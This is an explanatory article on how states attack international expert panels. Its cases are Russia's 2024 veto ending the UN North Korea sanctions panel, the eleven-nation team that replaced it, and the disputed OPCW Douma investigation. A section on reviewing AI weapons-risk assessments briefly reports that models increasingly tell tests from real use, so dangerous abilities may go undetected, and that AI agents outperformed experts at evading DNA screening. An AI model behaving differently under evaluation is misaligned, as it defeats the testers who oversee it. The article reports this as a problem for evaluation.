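# Political attacks on international expert panels and their technical findings

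## What do international expert panels do, and how can a state attack one?

An international expert panel is a group of specialists whom governments appoint, through a body such as the United Nations, to establish or assess technical facts. Such panels have traced smuggled weapons, investigated reports of torture and chemical attacks, and summarized what scientists know about the climate. The decision that creates a panel, called its mandate, defines its task and sets its end date. A technical finding is a panel's conclusion about what happened or what is true, as distinct from its advice on what to do. An attribution is a finding about who was responsible for an event. Panels have no police or courts, but their findings can lead to a government losing aid, trade or reputation. Some governments have responded by trying to close a panel, cut off its money, discredit its work or take control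 of it.

Governments have their own intelligence services and scientists, but they still hand fact-finding to outsiders, partly for practical reasons. In the 1990s the UN Security Council began to impose many more sanctions. Diplomats from all fifteen Council members sat on the committees that ran them, and they struggled to tell from New York whether anyone was complying. Kapoor (2024) traces the modern sanctions panel to this problem in *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees*. In 1995 the Council set up a commission to monitor the arms embargo on Rwanda, which almost nobody had enforced until then.

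States also use expert panels because one government's claims about a rival convince few people outside its own alliances. Lesch (2023) argues in *Contested Facts* that international organisations send fact-finding missions both to get the knowledge they need and to justify what they then decide. Lesch counts 78 UN missions since 1960, 30 of them from the 2010s. A panel is useful because it is independent, but the states that create it keep control of its budget, term and appointments, which leaves it vulnerable. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues find in *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* that states control international bodies in much the same ways as governments control agencies at home. Most of the attacks described below are hostile uses of these ordinary controls.

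### Three kinds of panel

Some panels monitor compliance, checking over months or years whether states, companies and armed groups obey a rule. The panel on Angola, which tracked the weapons, oil and diamonds of the rebel group UNITA, was the model for many later ones. In March 2000 its experts named private companies and sitting heads of state, in Europe as well as Africa, that had helped to break the sanctions on UNITA.

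Other teams investigate an event. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, sent its Fact-Finding Mission to Syria in 2014 to determine whether anyone had used chemicals as weapons there.

Some expert panels judge how well published research supports a conclusion, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. They do not collect evidence in the field.

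Each type of panel is vulnerable to attack in a different way. A compliance monitor needs its mandate renewed repeatedly. An investigating team needs to reach a site and its witnesses before the evidence is gone. A science body draws on thousands of studies, and one bad citation can embarrass the whole body.

### From mandate to use

The simplest way to end a panel is to let its mandate run out. The Security Council typically decides once a year whether to renew each sanctions panel. Renewal is a substantive decision, so any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it with a veto, even without majority support. UN News' *General Assembly debates Russia's veto of DPR Korea sanctions panel* recounts how Russia vetoed the renewal of the North Korea panel in 2024. A year earlier, Russia had proposed dissolving the panel on Mali,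 where it reportedly had military operations. When other members refused, it vetoed the entire Mali sanctions regime. A mandate's wording can also make a panel easier to attack. Lesch notes that a mandate invites accusations of bias if it covers only one side of a conflict or presumes that violations have taken place, so a panel's supporters can harm it when they draft its mandate.

A state can also attack a panel by withholding money. Member states pay assessed contributions, which they owe, and voluntary contributions, which they choose to give. Most sanctions panels depend on the UN's regular budget, which is funded by assessed contributions, but the team that monitors sanctions on the Taliban, al-Qaida and the Islamic State draws on a trust fund for voluntary payments. A government breaches an obligation if it withholds an assessed contribution but not if it stops a voluntary one, though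 the gap in the budget is just as large either way.

The UN Secretariat then recruits the experts and sends a draft list to the sanctions committee, which decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision by formally objecting. Kapoor adds that the objector need not give reasons. In September 2021 Russia held up the panels for South Sudan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Central African Republic and Mali. Diplomats quoted in AP's *UN diplomats* (2021) said that Russia called the panels geographically unbalanced and some of their members partial. They also said that three investigations were already running late. Reuters' *Flouting U.N. sanctions in Africa?* (2021) added that Russia wanted more Russians on the panels.

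A state can also try to place a friendly expert on a panel, which attracts less attention than blocking an unfriendly one. Council members sometimes lobby discreetly for their own nationals. The extreme form is capture, in which a party with a stake in the result controls a panel's membership, leadership, information or conclusions. Experts already in post are also vulnerable to pressure because they serve on one-year contracts. Some told the High Level Review of United Nations Sanctions, whose *Compendium* appeared in 2015, that having to interview again for their own jobs compromised their independence, although the same procedure lets the UN drop people who do poor work.

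A sanctions panel cannot compel anyone to produce documents, and an investigating team ordinarily needs a state's consent to visit. The North Korea panel reported in 2016 that about 40% of its requests to member states had gone unanswered. In 2012 UN experts accused Rwanda of breaking the arms embargo on the Congo, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Union suspended aid. In March 2013 Rwanda refused visas to two of the Congo experts. Lesch argues that evidence gathered on site is more likely to be credible. A state that keeps investigators out therefore weakens their finding and can later complain that it is weak.

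The analysis is open to dispute, partly because sanctions panels set their own methods. Their standard of proof is closer to "more likely than not" than to the criminal court's "beyond reasonable doubt". UN lawyers reportedly advise panels to have two independent, verifiable sources for each allegation, but it is unclear how consistently panels follow this advice. This leaves room for discrediting, which means trying to make people disbelieve findings by attacking the evidence, methods, members or motives behind them. States also pressure experts before a report is finished. They cannot force a change, but a specialist whom Kapoor consulted called such pressure "common", and states use it to strengthen claims as well as to soften them. The United States reportedly briefed the North Korea panel on how to do its work, but excluded the panel's Russian and Chinese members.

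States can delay a panel's findings at the approval or publication stage. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, experts write the reports but governments approve the summaries for policymakers. Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator for developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that approval at the IPCC has grown harder as climate change has become more politicised. Sanctions reports pass through a committee of states, and permanent members of the Security Council have held up some that accused them or their partners. In 2016, Russia blocked a report on gold mining by a militia in Darfur. Under a consensus rule, the obstructing state may not have to identify itself. After a dispute over Iran sanctions had deadlocked the Council for a record eight months, a statement appealed to "those who continue to withhold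 agreement" without naming anyone, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026).

A panel's published findings have an effect only if others act on them. Prosecutors in Belgium and the Netherlands have built cases on panel reports, and Rwanda lost aid when governments acted on a panel's findings. But governments often do not act. Sanctions committees can ignore a panel's recommendations, and the Council has at times done no more than "take note" of a report. A hostile state can therefore leave the panel alone and try to persuade other governments and the public to disregard its findings.

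A state has more ways to attack a panel if it sits on the UN Security Council. Permanent members have a veto, and any member of a sanctions committee can object to a proposed expert. Other states can only refuse visas, withhold documents or money, and dispute the findings. Rwanda had no Council seat in 2012 and could not stop the experts from publishing their allegations.

### Telling an attack from fair criticism

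Panels make mistakes, and some complaints about them are well founded. Ricart (2008), in *Due Process of Law in the Fact Finding work*, held sanctions panels to principles from human rights law and the practice of earlier inquiries. PassBlue's *Playing Fair With Sanctions* (2018) said that UN sanctions are frequently criticised as unfair and that this criticism is "not without justification". Kapoor describes how experts may name a person or firm in a report, later drop the inquiry for lack of evidence, and never say so in public. Panels also do not consistently offer those they name a chance to reply.

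Three questions help to distinguish criticism from attack: whether the objection addresses the evidence, whether a correction would satisfy the objector, and whether the objector applies the same standard to findings that suit it.

An objection addresses the evidence when it points to something others can check, such as a misdated photograph or a witness who was elsewhere that day. Complaints about an expert's nationality or employer can also be legitimate, but the critic needs to explain how the supposed bias altered the finding. A critic who cares about accuracy can say what correction would settle the matter, and drops the point once it is settled. Someone bent on discrediting the panel will meet each answer with a new objection, or will accept no remedy short of closing the panel. Equal treatment of allies and rivals takes longest to establish because it requires a track record. A government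 is not defending a standard of evidence if it dismisses anonymous sources when they implicate an ally but cites them when they implicate a rival.

The answers will not always agree, as Russia's 2021 objection shows. Russia objected to who sat on the panels and not to any finding, which counts against the objection. But geographical balance is a genuine UN criterion that the Secretariat has reportedly found difficult to meet, and a different list of names could in principle have answered the complaint. However, Reuters reported that the remedy Russia wanted was more Russians on the panels. Russia seems to have used a real defect to serve its own interests.

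A complaint can be true whatever the motive behind it. UN News' *World News in Brief* reported that, after the North Korea veto, the American diplomat Robert Wood said Russia had acted solely because the panel had begun to report violations within Russia's jurisdiction. Even if Wood was right, Russia's criticisms of the panel could still have been correct. The companies that an early panel on the Congo accused of fuelling the war there had an obvious interest in protesting, but they still deserved a right of reply. In 2006 a Security Council working group recommended such a right, along with better corroboration. Experts disagree about how far such reforms should go. The *Compendium* shows that some told the High Level Review that clear public methods would make states more willing to share information, while others feared that standard rules would reduce their flexibility and independence.

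### Reviewing national assessments of AI weapons risk

Governments have begun to produce a new kind of technical finding, the AI weapons-risk assessment, in which they evaluate whether AI systems could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or carry out major cyberattacks. They try to measure uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI system compared with other available tools. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), those tools are search engines, openly available documents and ordinary software. If 20 out of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with the internet alone, and 26 out of 100 complete it with the internet and an AI model, the uplift is six percentage points. A tester could not calculate this without the internet-only group. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the term is also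 used in research on human performance for any measurable gain from AI, harmful or not.

Measurements of uplift vary with the model, the people and the task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviews the biological studies. An OpenAI experiment with 100 participants found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically non-significant gain over using the internet alone. In a randomised study of 153 people, models from mid-2025 did not significantly help novices complete laboratory tasks related to making viruses, though novices who used them got somewhat further. But AI agents working on their own beat the median expert at designing DNA fragments and at evading the screening of DNA orders. The two human trials tested models far weaker than today's, so the present risk could be higher than their results suggest.

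Testing has also become harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. Two competent governments could therefore examine the same model and honestly disagree.

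Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a disagreement is honest. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the US Commerce Department body that assesses new models, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) disclosed. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not publish it, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. In November the administration declined to hand over key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

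An international AI weapons-risk review panel would check assessments of this kind. Its experts would ask whether a government's testers had used a fair comparison group and enough participants, whether they had drawn out the model's full ability, and whether the model might have behaved differently because it was being tested. They might repeat some tests. They would then publish a technical finding on whether the evidence supports the government's conclusion, and leave governments to decide what to do about the model. Some material would have to stay confidential. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Canadian AI safety institute's position that evaluators should be open about their methods but withhold sensitive data on weapons and cyberattacks. The panel would judge other people's studies, as a science body does, but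 would depend on what governments chose to show it, like a sanctions monitor.

No such panel exists. The UN AI Panel, whose 40 experts the General Assembly appointed in February 2026, synthesises existing research, as does the *International AI Safety Report*. The closest equivalent is a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, but its first guidance document, completed in 2026, covers how to run a test, not whether a member's conclusions are sound. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, judges that many of the wider talks on AI and international security are still exploratory. Existing arms-control bodies cannot easily take on the role either. *The world has arms control regimes*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes one that has deep expertise in its field but no authority over AI companies.

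## How did Russia end the UN panel on North Korea sanctions, and what replaced it?

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, and from 2009 an expert panel reported on who was breaking them. Russia ended the panel in March 2024 by vetoing the renewal of its mandate. The sanctions still bind every UN member. In October 2024 eleven governments set up their own monitoring team. The team has published detailed allegations against Russia, but it has no UN mandate and relies heavily on information from the governments that run it.

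### How the panel worked

The Security Council created the panel in June 2009, after North Korea's second nuclear test. *Resolution 1874 (2009)* asked the Secretary-General to appoint up to seven experts for an initial period of one year. Under the direction of the Council's North Korea sanctions committee, they would gather and analyse information about violations and recommend improvements. The panel later grew to eight members. It always included an expert from each of the Council's five permanent members, plus Japan and South Korea, which was unusual for a sanctions panel (Green, Gowan and Ungar, 2024, *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea*). Chinese and Russian experts therefore helped to write reports about suspected violations in China and Russia.

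Member states supplied much of the panel's evidence. According to the United Nations' summary of the mandate, the experts also sent questions to governments, companies and individuals, and the Council encouraged states to let them visit and inspect seized goods. The experts' fields included nuclear weapons, missiles, customs, finance and shipping.

The experts usually drafted two reports a year and submitted each one to the Council after the sanctions committee had discussed it. The committee could question a report but did not have to endorse it. The panel delivered twenty reports, the last 615 pages long. Many governments used the reports to improve their customs and export controls, and companies used them to avoid accidentally helping smugglers. According to *Unfettering North Korea*, an article on the Japanese site Nippon.com, a 2021 report that covered smuggling at sea led to a seizure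 by the United States.

Each spring the Council had to vote to keep the panel for another year. For fourteen years it did so unanimously.

### Findings that embarrassed governments

In 2017 the Council limited North Korea's imports of refined petroleum to 500,000 barrels a year. The panel's last report, dated March 2024, concluded that the country had probably broken the limit for the sixth year in a row. By the end of September 2023 North Korea had probably imported two or three times the annual limit, and its tankers had made 87 deliveries. According to 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024), 55 member states called for action over the breaches, but Russia and China blocked it.

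Some of the panel's findings on oil were awkward for China. In July 2023, a letter at the centre of a diplomatic row over oil tankers cited the panel's observations of the ships' locations and movements. China's foreign ministry replied that the country "has always earnestly fulfilled its international obligations", Hong Kong Free Press (2023) reported.

Other findings were uncomfortable for the governments that supported the sanctions. The panel was investigating 58 suspected cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies over about six years, which it thought had earned North Korea about $3 billion. Some member states apparently believed such thefts brought in half the country's foreign income. The reviewer for 38 North, a former sanctions specialist, judged from the oil and cryptocurrency figures that the sanctions had "reached a failure point".

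The panel's findings about Russia concerned arms, which UN sanctions forbid North Korea to export and other states to buy from it. In its last report, the panel described the voyages of two Russian cargo ships, the *Angara* and the *Maria*. Member states told the experts that the *Angara* was a known ammunition carrier and had moved hundreds of containers from the North Korean port of Rajin to the Russian port of Dunay. On 12 September 2023, it delivered 300 containers from Rajin to a Russian naval facility. Other information suggested that the cargo was explosive and that trains then took it to a military depot near the front in Ukraine.

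None of this directly proved what was in the containers. Green and colleagues note that the experts acknowledged that solid information about the scale of the trade was hard to find. Green and colleagues also note that the report mentioned an allegation that Ukrainian forces had used a North Korean missile system.

### Pressure on the panel before 2024

Publication was slow from the start. The panel dated its first full report 12 May 2010, but the UN Security Council did not circulate it until 5 November. The Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2010), which released the report, gave no reason for the delay.

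Russia and China also began to press for weaker sanctions. Russia called for a gradual review in 2018, and a year later both countries proposed lifting some sanctions on humanitarian grounds, according to the Lowy Institute's *Monitoring without mandate* (2025). In May 2022 they vetoed new sanctions.

The panel's Chinese and Russian experts regularly challenged their colleagues' evidence and analysis. In 2021 the Chinese expert added dissenting footnotes to a report, which was rare. In 2023 a report leaked before it reached the Council, and Chinese officials said the leak cast doubt on the members' respect for confidentiality. That was a fair complaint about procedure, but it did not show that anything in the report was wrong.

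Some panel members also questioned whether they had the authority to report on individual missile launches. When the mandate came up for renewal in 2023, Russia tried to narrow the panel's work (Davenport, 2024, *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*). It still voted for the renewal, as it had in 2022, a month after it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### The negotiations and the veto

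By late 2023 Council members expected Russia to object to the next renewal but did not know whether it would use its veto. The United States, which writes the Council's resolutions on North Korea, circulated a first draft of the renewal on 26 February 2024.

According to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024), American diplomats put a third draft "under silence" on 15 March after three rounds of talks, meaning it would count as agreed unless a member objected by 18 March. China and Russia objected, and they objected again to a fourth draft on 21 March. The United States then scheduled a vote on a fifth draft for 22 March but postponed it at the last moment to allow more talks. The text did not change again.

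China apparently wanted fewer reports and more control over them. It proposed dropping the panel's midterm report and requiring the committee to endorse each report before the Council received it. Under the committee's consensus rule, any Council member could then have blocked a report. China also wanted the committee to report to the Council every 120 days instead of every 90.

The sanctions had no end date. Russia reportedly asked for a sunset clause, under which they would lapse unless the Council renewed them each year.

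South Korea wanted to protect the panel's powers, so it asked for wording to confirm that the experts could report on individual incidents. China and Russia opposed this, and the American drafters settled for language about keeping the committee "informed" of violations.

The final text, the UN Security Council's *United States of America: draft resolution* (2024), made several concessions. The midterm report would become confidential, although the panel would brief all UN members on it orally. The committee would report every 120 days, as China had asked. The Council would also review by 30 April 2025 whether the sanctions were still appropriate. The draft did not include a sunset clause or require the committee to endorse reports.

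On 28 March thirteen members voted in favour, Russia voted against and China abstained. Green and colleagues report that Chinese diplomats said they lacked the leverage to stop a Russian veto. Many other diplomats concluded that Russia had always intended to veto and had chosen a demand that the United States was bound to refuse.

Two weeks later, when the General Assembly debated the veto, Russia said it would propose its own resolution to extend the panel, according to Security Council Report's *May 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024). Russia found little support and dropped the idea.

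In April, three of the panel's experts travelled to Ukraine to establish the origin of a missile that had hit Kharkiv on 2 January. The attack killed one person there and injured 45, according to Euromaidan Press (2024). The experts identified the missile as a North Korean ballistic missile of the Hwasong-11 series and concluded that its transfer had violated the arms embargo. The press reported the finding as the panel's mandate was about to expire. The panel closed on 30 April, after a farewell breakfast with Council diplomats.

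### Russia's case and the replies

Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, defended the veto by arguing that the sanctions had failed and that the panel served the West. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* (2024) summarises the debate. Russia objected that the sanctions were open-ended, had neither achieved their aims nor encouraged dialogue, and imposed a heavy burden on ordinary North Koreans. China did not join the veto, but it agreed that sanctions should not be indefinite and that these had harmed civilians.

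Parts of this argument are sound. North Korea tested more than 100 ballistic missiles between January 2021 and early 2024, and the Lowy Institute accepts that the sanctions hindered humanitarian organisations. But South Korean officials believe that the sanctions slowed the weapons programmes and gave South Korea time to build up its defences. A week before the vote, the chair of the 1718 sanctions committee said in the *Chair's statement* (2024) that the committee had approved the vast majority of requests for humanitarian exemptions since 2018, a total of 99.

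However, this does not mean that the Council should have stopped monitoring the sanctions. Governments need to know who is breaking a rule to decide whether to enforce it, change it or abandon it. The panel had called attention to the need for humanitarian relief, so its work could support part of Russia's case. Malta's delegate argued that the Council should discuss the future of the sanctions separately from the panel's mandate.

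Russia tried to discredit the panel itself. Its representative called the panel "a weapon" and accused it of printing biased information, analysing newspaper headlines and relying on poor-quality photographs. Some of the panel's evidence was incomplete, most importantly on the arms shipments, but in the UN's summary of the debate, Russia did not identify any finding that was wrong. The main change Russia reportedly sought in the negotiations, an annual vote on the sanctions, would not have improved the panel's evidence. The panel also reported an allegation against Ukraine, which is hard to square with the accusation that it worked for the West.

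Other members accused Russia of covering up its own violations. South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught. The *Joint Statement Following Russia's Veto of the Mandate Renewal* (Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, 2024), issued by the United States, France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, called the veto an attempt to silence independent investigations. Russia replied that these remarks showed that Western states wanted the panel in order to spread "unfounded insinuations" about Russia. It added that the United States, which had recently used its veto four times to protect Israel, had no right to lecture others.

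The timing supports the accusation of a cover-up. Russia voted to renew the panel in March 2023. Governments that tracked the arms trade say North Korean ammunition began reaching Russia that September. The panel investigated the shipments, and Russia vetoed the next renewal. But Russia had wanted to loosen the sanctions since 2018, long before it needed North Korean shells. In CSIS's *Russia's Veto* (2024), Victor Cha and Ellen Kim describe the veto as the third step in dismantling the sanctions, after Russia had stopped complying with them and had blocked new ones. Russia probably had both motives, since it gained from weaker sanctions in general and from less scrutiny of its own purchases.

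### Why one veto was enough

A veto can only prevent a decision, so its effect depends on what will happen if the Council does nothing.

The sanctions had no end date, so to lift them Russia would have needed nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, the United Kingdom or France. The panel would close on 30 April unless the Council adopted a new resolution, so Russia could end it alone by vetoing the renewal. Russia had used its veto the same way in 2017 to close the UN-OPCW Joint Investigative Mechanism, which investigated chemical attacks in Syria.

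The sunset clause mattered so much because it would have made the sanctions as vulnerable as the panel. From the following year, Russia could have ended them with a single vote. The review that the Americans offered did not carry this risk, because the sanctions would have stayed in place if members had failed to agree by the review date. The Council had already promised in 2009 to keep the sanctions under review, and the draft only set a date for doing so.

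The sanctions committee survived too, because it did not depend on an annual vote. It still maintains the list of people and organisations under sanctions, and amended an entry on 13 November 2026, according to a UN notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). However, it lost its investigators, and although its chair could in theory collect evidence directly, Russia or China could object even to a request for information or an invitation to a speaker.

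### The search for a replacement

On 1 May 2024, the day after the panel closed, the American ambassador criticised Russia in a statement on behalf of 50 states and the European Union. At the end of June the Council held a public meeting on North Korean arms transfers. With no panel to call on, it heard from the UN's disarmament chief and the head of Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, according to Security Council Report's *August 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024). Any Council member can request such briefings, but they do not replace the full-time work of the panel's eight experts.

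Some states, mostly Western, suggested that the General Assembly could create a new monitor. No country has a veto there, and the Assembly had already set up bodies to investigate abuses in Syria. But Japan and South Korea doubted that a convincing majority would support the idea. Many governments did not see North Korea as their concern and did not want to quarrel with China and Russia. A narrow win would have weakened the new body's authority. Chinese diplomats also warned that the Assembly would be intruding on the Security Council's responsibilities.

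The remaining option was a monitor outside the UN. Green and colleagues suggested an office in a neutral country, staffed by people from states that were not American allies, to collect reports of violations and pass them to the Council. They expected Russia and China to dismiss even such an office. The governments that acted chose the simpler option of doing the monitoring themselves.

### The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team

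On 16 October 2024, eleven countries announced the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT): the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. The team held its first meeting in Washington in February 2025.

MSMT's first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), appeared that May and continued the inquiry the panel was pursuing when it closed. According to the report, North Korea had sent Russia more than 20,000 containers of munitions and related equipment since September 2023, as well as at least 100 ballistic missiles and over 11,000 soldiers in 2024. In return, Russia had provided air-defence equipment and data that helped North Korea improve its missiles' guidance. The report listed the registration numbers of aircraft that had carried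 missile cargo and named four Russian ships, including the *Angara* and the *Maria*.

The team supported some of these claims better than others. For many, its only source was an unnamed "MSMT participating state". One such state estimated that Russian ships had delivered up to 9 million artillery and rocket rounds in 2024. The Open Source Centre, a research group that used public information, estimated between 4.2 and 5.8 million over a longer period, from August 2023 to March 2025. The two estimates did not cover exactly the same types of ammunition, which may explain some of the difference. But the team did not reconcile them, and readers could not check how the unnamed state had arrived at its figure.

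The evidence about missiles was much easier to check. Investigators from Conflict Armament Research had examined wreckage in Ukraine and published photographs. They identified the missile that hit Kharkiv from its steering parts, the pattern of bolts around its igniter and the Korean characters on some components. A part from another missile bore the number 113, which may stand for 2024 in North Korea's calendar. If so, Russia fired the missile within months of its manufacture. Russia and North Korea had also confirmed the claim about troops by acknowledging the deployment in April 2025.

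In October 2025 the team published a report on North Korea's cyberattacks and its IT workers abroad. The next, MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), followed in September 2026. The Council had ordered all countries to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019, because their government takes most of their wages and uses part of the money to fund its weapons. The team estimated that between 35,600 and 101,280 were still working in at least 17 countries, and that they had earned the North Korean government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Most were in China. In Russia, some were building military drones, and the team accused the Russian government of using a visa scheme to disguise workers as students.

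The upper estimate of the number of workers is nearly three times the lower one, so the report is much stronger evidence that the practice continues than of its size. It also cannot show whether the closure of the panel made matters worse. The panel's last report had already put the number of workers at more than 100,000, in about 40 countries. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) describes a finding by a human rights group in Seoul that North Korea's banned coal exports have rebounded in the absence of UN oversight. That rebound is also hard to attribute to the panel's closure, because the panel had reported illegal coal exports while it was still operating, and Russia's need for North Korean support grew over the same period.

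### How the team compares with the panel

The most important difference is membership. The UN required the panel's members to be independent experts, although some diplomats doubted that all of them were. The new team's members are governments that all want to enforce the sanctions. The team has no Russian or Chinese member who could delay a report or weaken its language. But it also has no member with a reason to challenge evidence against Russia or China, as those countries' experts did on the panel, sometimes obstructively. Because the team has no international mandate, it is not an expert panel in the sense used here.

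The team's legal standing is also weaker. The Security Council had urged every state to cooperate with the panel, but no UN body has asked anyone to cooperate with the team. In MSMT's *Letter dated 29 May 2025* (2025), the eleven governments told the Council that the team "does not replace the Panel". They asked for their first report to be circulated as a Council document and encouraged the sanctions committee to consider it. The committee still works by consensus, so Russia can block it from acting on the report. But Russia cannot veto the team itself, which can continue for as long as its members want.

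The panel had the Council's backing to question any UN member, although many requests went unanswered. The team relies mainly on information from its members, including satellite images and intelligence, and on public sources. It probably has better information about some arms shipments than the panel had. But outsiders have more difficulty judging that information, because governments rarely explain how they obtained the intelligence they share.

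The team has been more careful than many UN panels about the right of reply. Before it published the labour report, it told 35 countries what it had found and gave them a chance to respond. It included replies that contained substantial new information or described action the country had taken.

The panel usually produced two broad reports a year, on subjects from nuclear reactors to banking. The team has produced fewer, each on a single subject. Its reports have given Russia more unwelcome publicity than the panel's last report, in which the arms trade was one topic among many. The veto did not stop other governments from publishing evidence about Russia's dealings with North Korea, if that was Russia's aim. But it did remove a source that Russia had helped to appoint and had repeatedly voted to renew, and whose reports most states accepted as impartial.

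North Korea rejects the team entirely. In October 2024 its foreign minister, Choe Son Hui, called it "utterly unlawful and illegitimate", according to JURIST's *North Korea condemns formation of US-led sanctions monitoring team* (2024). Choe argued that the team and the sanctions both violated the UN Charter's rule against intervening in a state's domestic affairs. This is a weak objection to the sanctions, because the rule makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which the Security Council invoked when it adopted them. After the labour report, North Korea dismissed the team as an American-backed "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*).

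The opinion of countries in neither camp matters more, since many of the ships, banks and workers are in their territory. The Lowy Institute warned in 2025 that such countries might ignore the team because it lacks the UN's legitimacy. Some evidently took it seriously enough to answer the notifications it sent before the labour report. But the clearest action since then has come from governments that already supported the team. In October 2026 the United States, Australia and the European Union imposed new sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers, and the eleven members and the EU welcomed the sanctions in a joint statement, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

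## What was disputed in the OPCW's investigation of the Douma attack?

On 7 April 2018, more than 40 people died in and around an apartment building in Douma, a besieged town near Damascus. In March 2019, the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon there. Syria and Russia said rebels had staged the attack. Two inspectors who worked on the case also objected to parts of the investigation, and leaked documents made their objections public. In January 2023, a second OPCW team concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped the chlorine from a helicopter.

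The dispute over Douma was mostly about evidence, whereas Russia closed the North Korea panel without showing that any of its findings were wrong. Some of the criticism of the Douma investigation came from inside the OPCW, which makes it harder to dismiss as a political attack.

### How the OPCW gained the power to assign blame

The Fact-Finding Mission had no power to say who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In 2015 the Security Council gave that task to a new body, the UN-OPCW Joint Investigative Mechanism. In an October 2017 report, the Mechanism blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack that killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia called its methods flawed, partly because its investigators had not visited the town. Russia had vetoed one renewal of the Mechanism's mandate two days before the report came out, and it vetoed two more in November. The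 Mechanism closed, leaving no international body with the power to name those responsible for later attacks.

Britain took the matter to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. On 27 June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation's own staff identify perpetrators in Syria, exceeding the required two-thirds majority. As the OPCW (2023) explains in its report on who carried out the Douma attack, the staff could do this only for incidents in which the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used, and on which the Mechanism had not reported. Russia argued that the members had exceeded their legal powers, and in 2022 it gave this as its reason for not helping the investigators.

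The vote did not change the Fact-Finding Mission's task. Its Douma report therefore named no perpetrator, as DW's *OPCW confirms chemical attack in Syria* (2019) noted. Identifying perpetrators became the job of the new Investigation and Identification Team, which began work in June 2019.

### The attack and the delayed inspection

By April 2018, Douma was the last opposition-held town in eastern Ghouta, an area on the edge of Damascus that government forces had besieged for five years. Talks with Jaysh al-Islam, the armed group that controlled the town, broke down on 6 April, and heavy airstrikes resumed. On the evening of 7 April, reports of a chemical attack spread on social media, along with videos of bodies on the floors of an apartment building, many with foam around their mouths. Jaysh al-Islam agreed to surrender the next morning.

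Investigators later focused on two yellow industrial gas cylinders, each about 1.4 metres long. One lay on the roof terrace of the building where people had died, with its nozzle over a hole in the concrete. The other lay on a bed in a different building, which was empty at the time, beneath a hole in the roof.

Syria accused Jaysh al-Islam's media wing of fabricating the incident. On 9 April Russia said its representatives had found no sign of chemical weapons in Douma. On 14 April the United States, the United Kingdom and France bombed Syrian government sites in response to the attack. Governments on both sides had committed to an account of what happened before any inspector reached the town.

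Syria asked for the mission, and the inspectors arrived in Damascus on 14 April. The OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2019) says they could not go straight to Douma because Syrian and Russian representatives warned of mines, explosives and sleeper cells, and the UN's security department agreed. On 18 April a hostile crowd confronted a security team checking the sites, and attackers fired at the team and threw a grenade. The inspectors examined the roof cylinder on 21 April and the bedroom cylinder on 25 April.

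By the time the inspectors arrived, residents had buried the dead. The OPCW told Syria it intended to exhume bodies, and Syria replied with a list of conditions. The OPCW eventually dropped the plan because so much time had passed, and it never had any autopsies. Syrian officials also said they had no authority to force open some locked apartments the inspectors wanted to see. Photographs show that before the inspectors came, someone had turned the roof cylinder and removed most of a metal frame beside it. The danger seems to have been real, so the delay does not prove obstruction, but the Syrian government and its Russian ally controlled the scene for most of that time.

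### What the Fact-Finding Mission concluded

The team brought back or received 129 samples and sent 44 of them to two laboratories. It interviewed 39 witnesses, 13 of them in Damascus, and consulted toxicologists and engineers. Its standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", which it defined as a reliable body of evidence, consistent with other information, tending to show that an event happened. UN commissions of inquiry commonly use this standard.

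The Mission stated its conclusions with different degrees of confidence. It had reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine as a weapon. It said that the chemical was "likely" chlorine gas and that it was "possible" the gas had come from the two cylinders.

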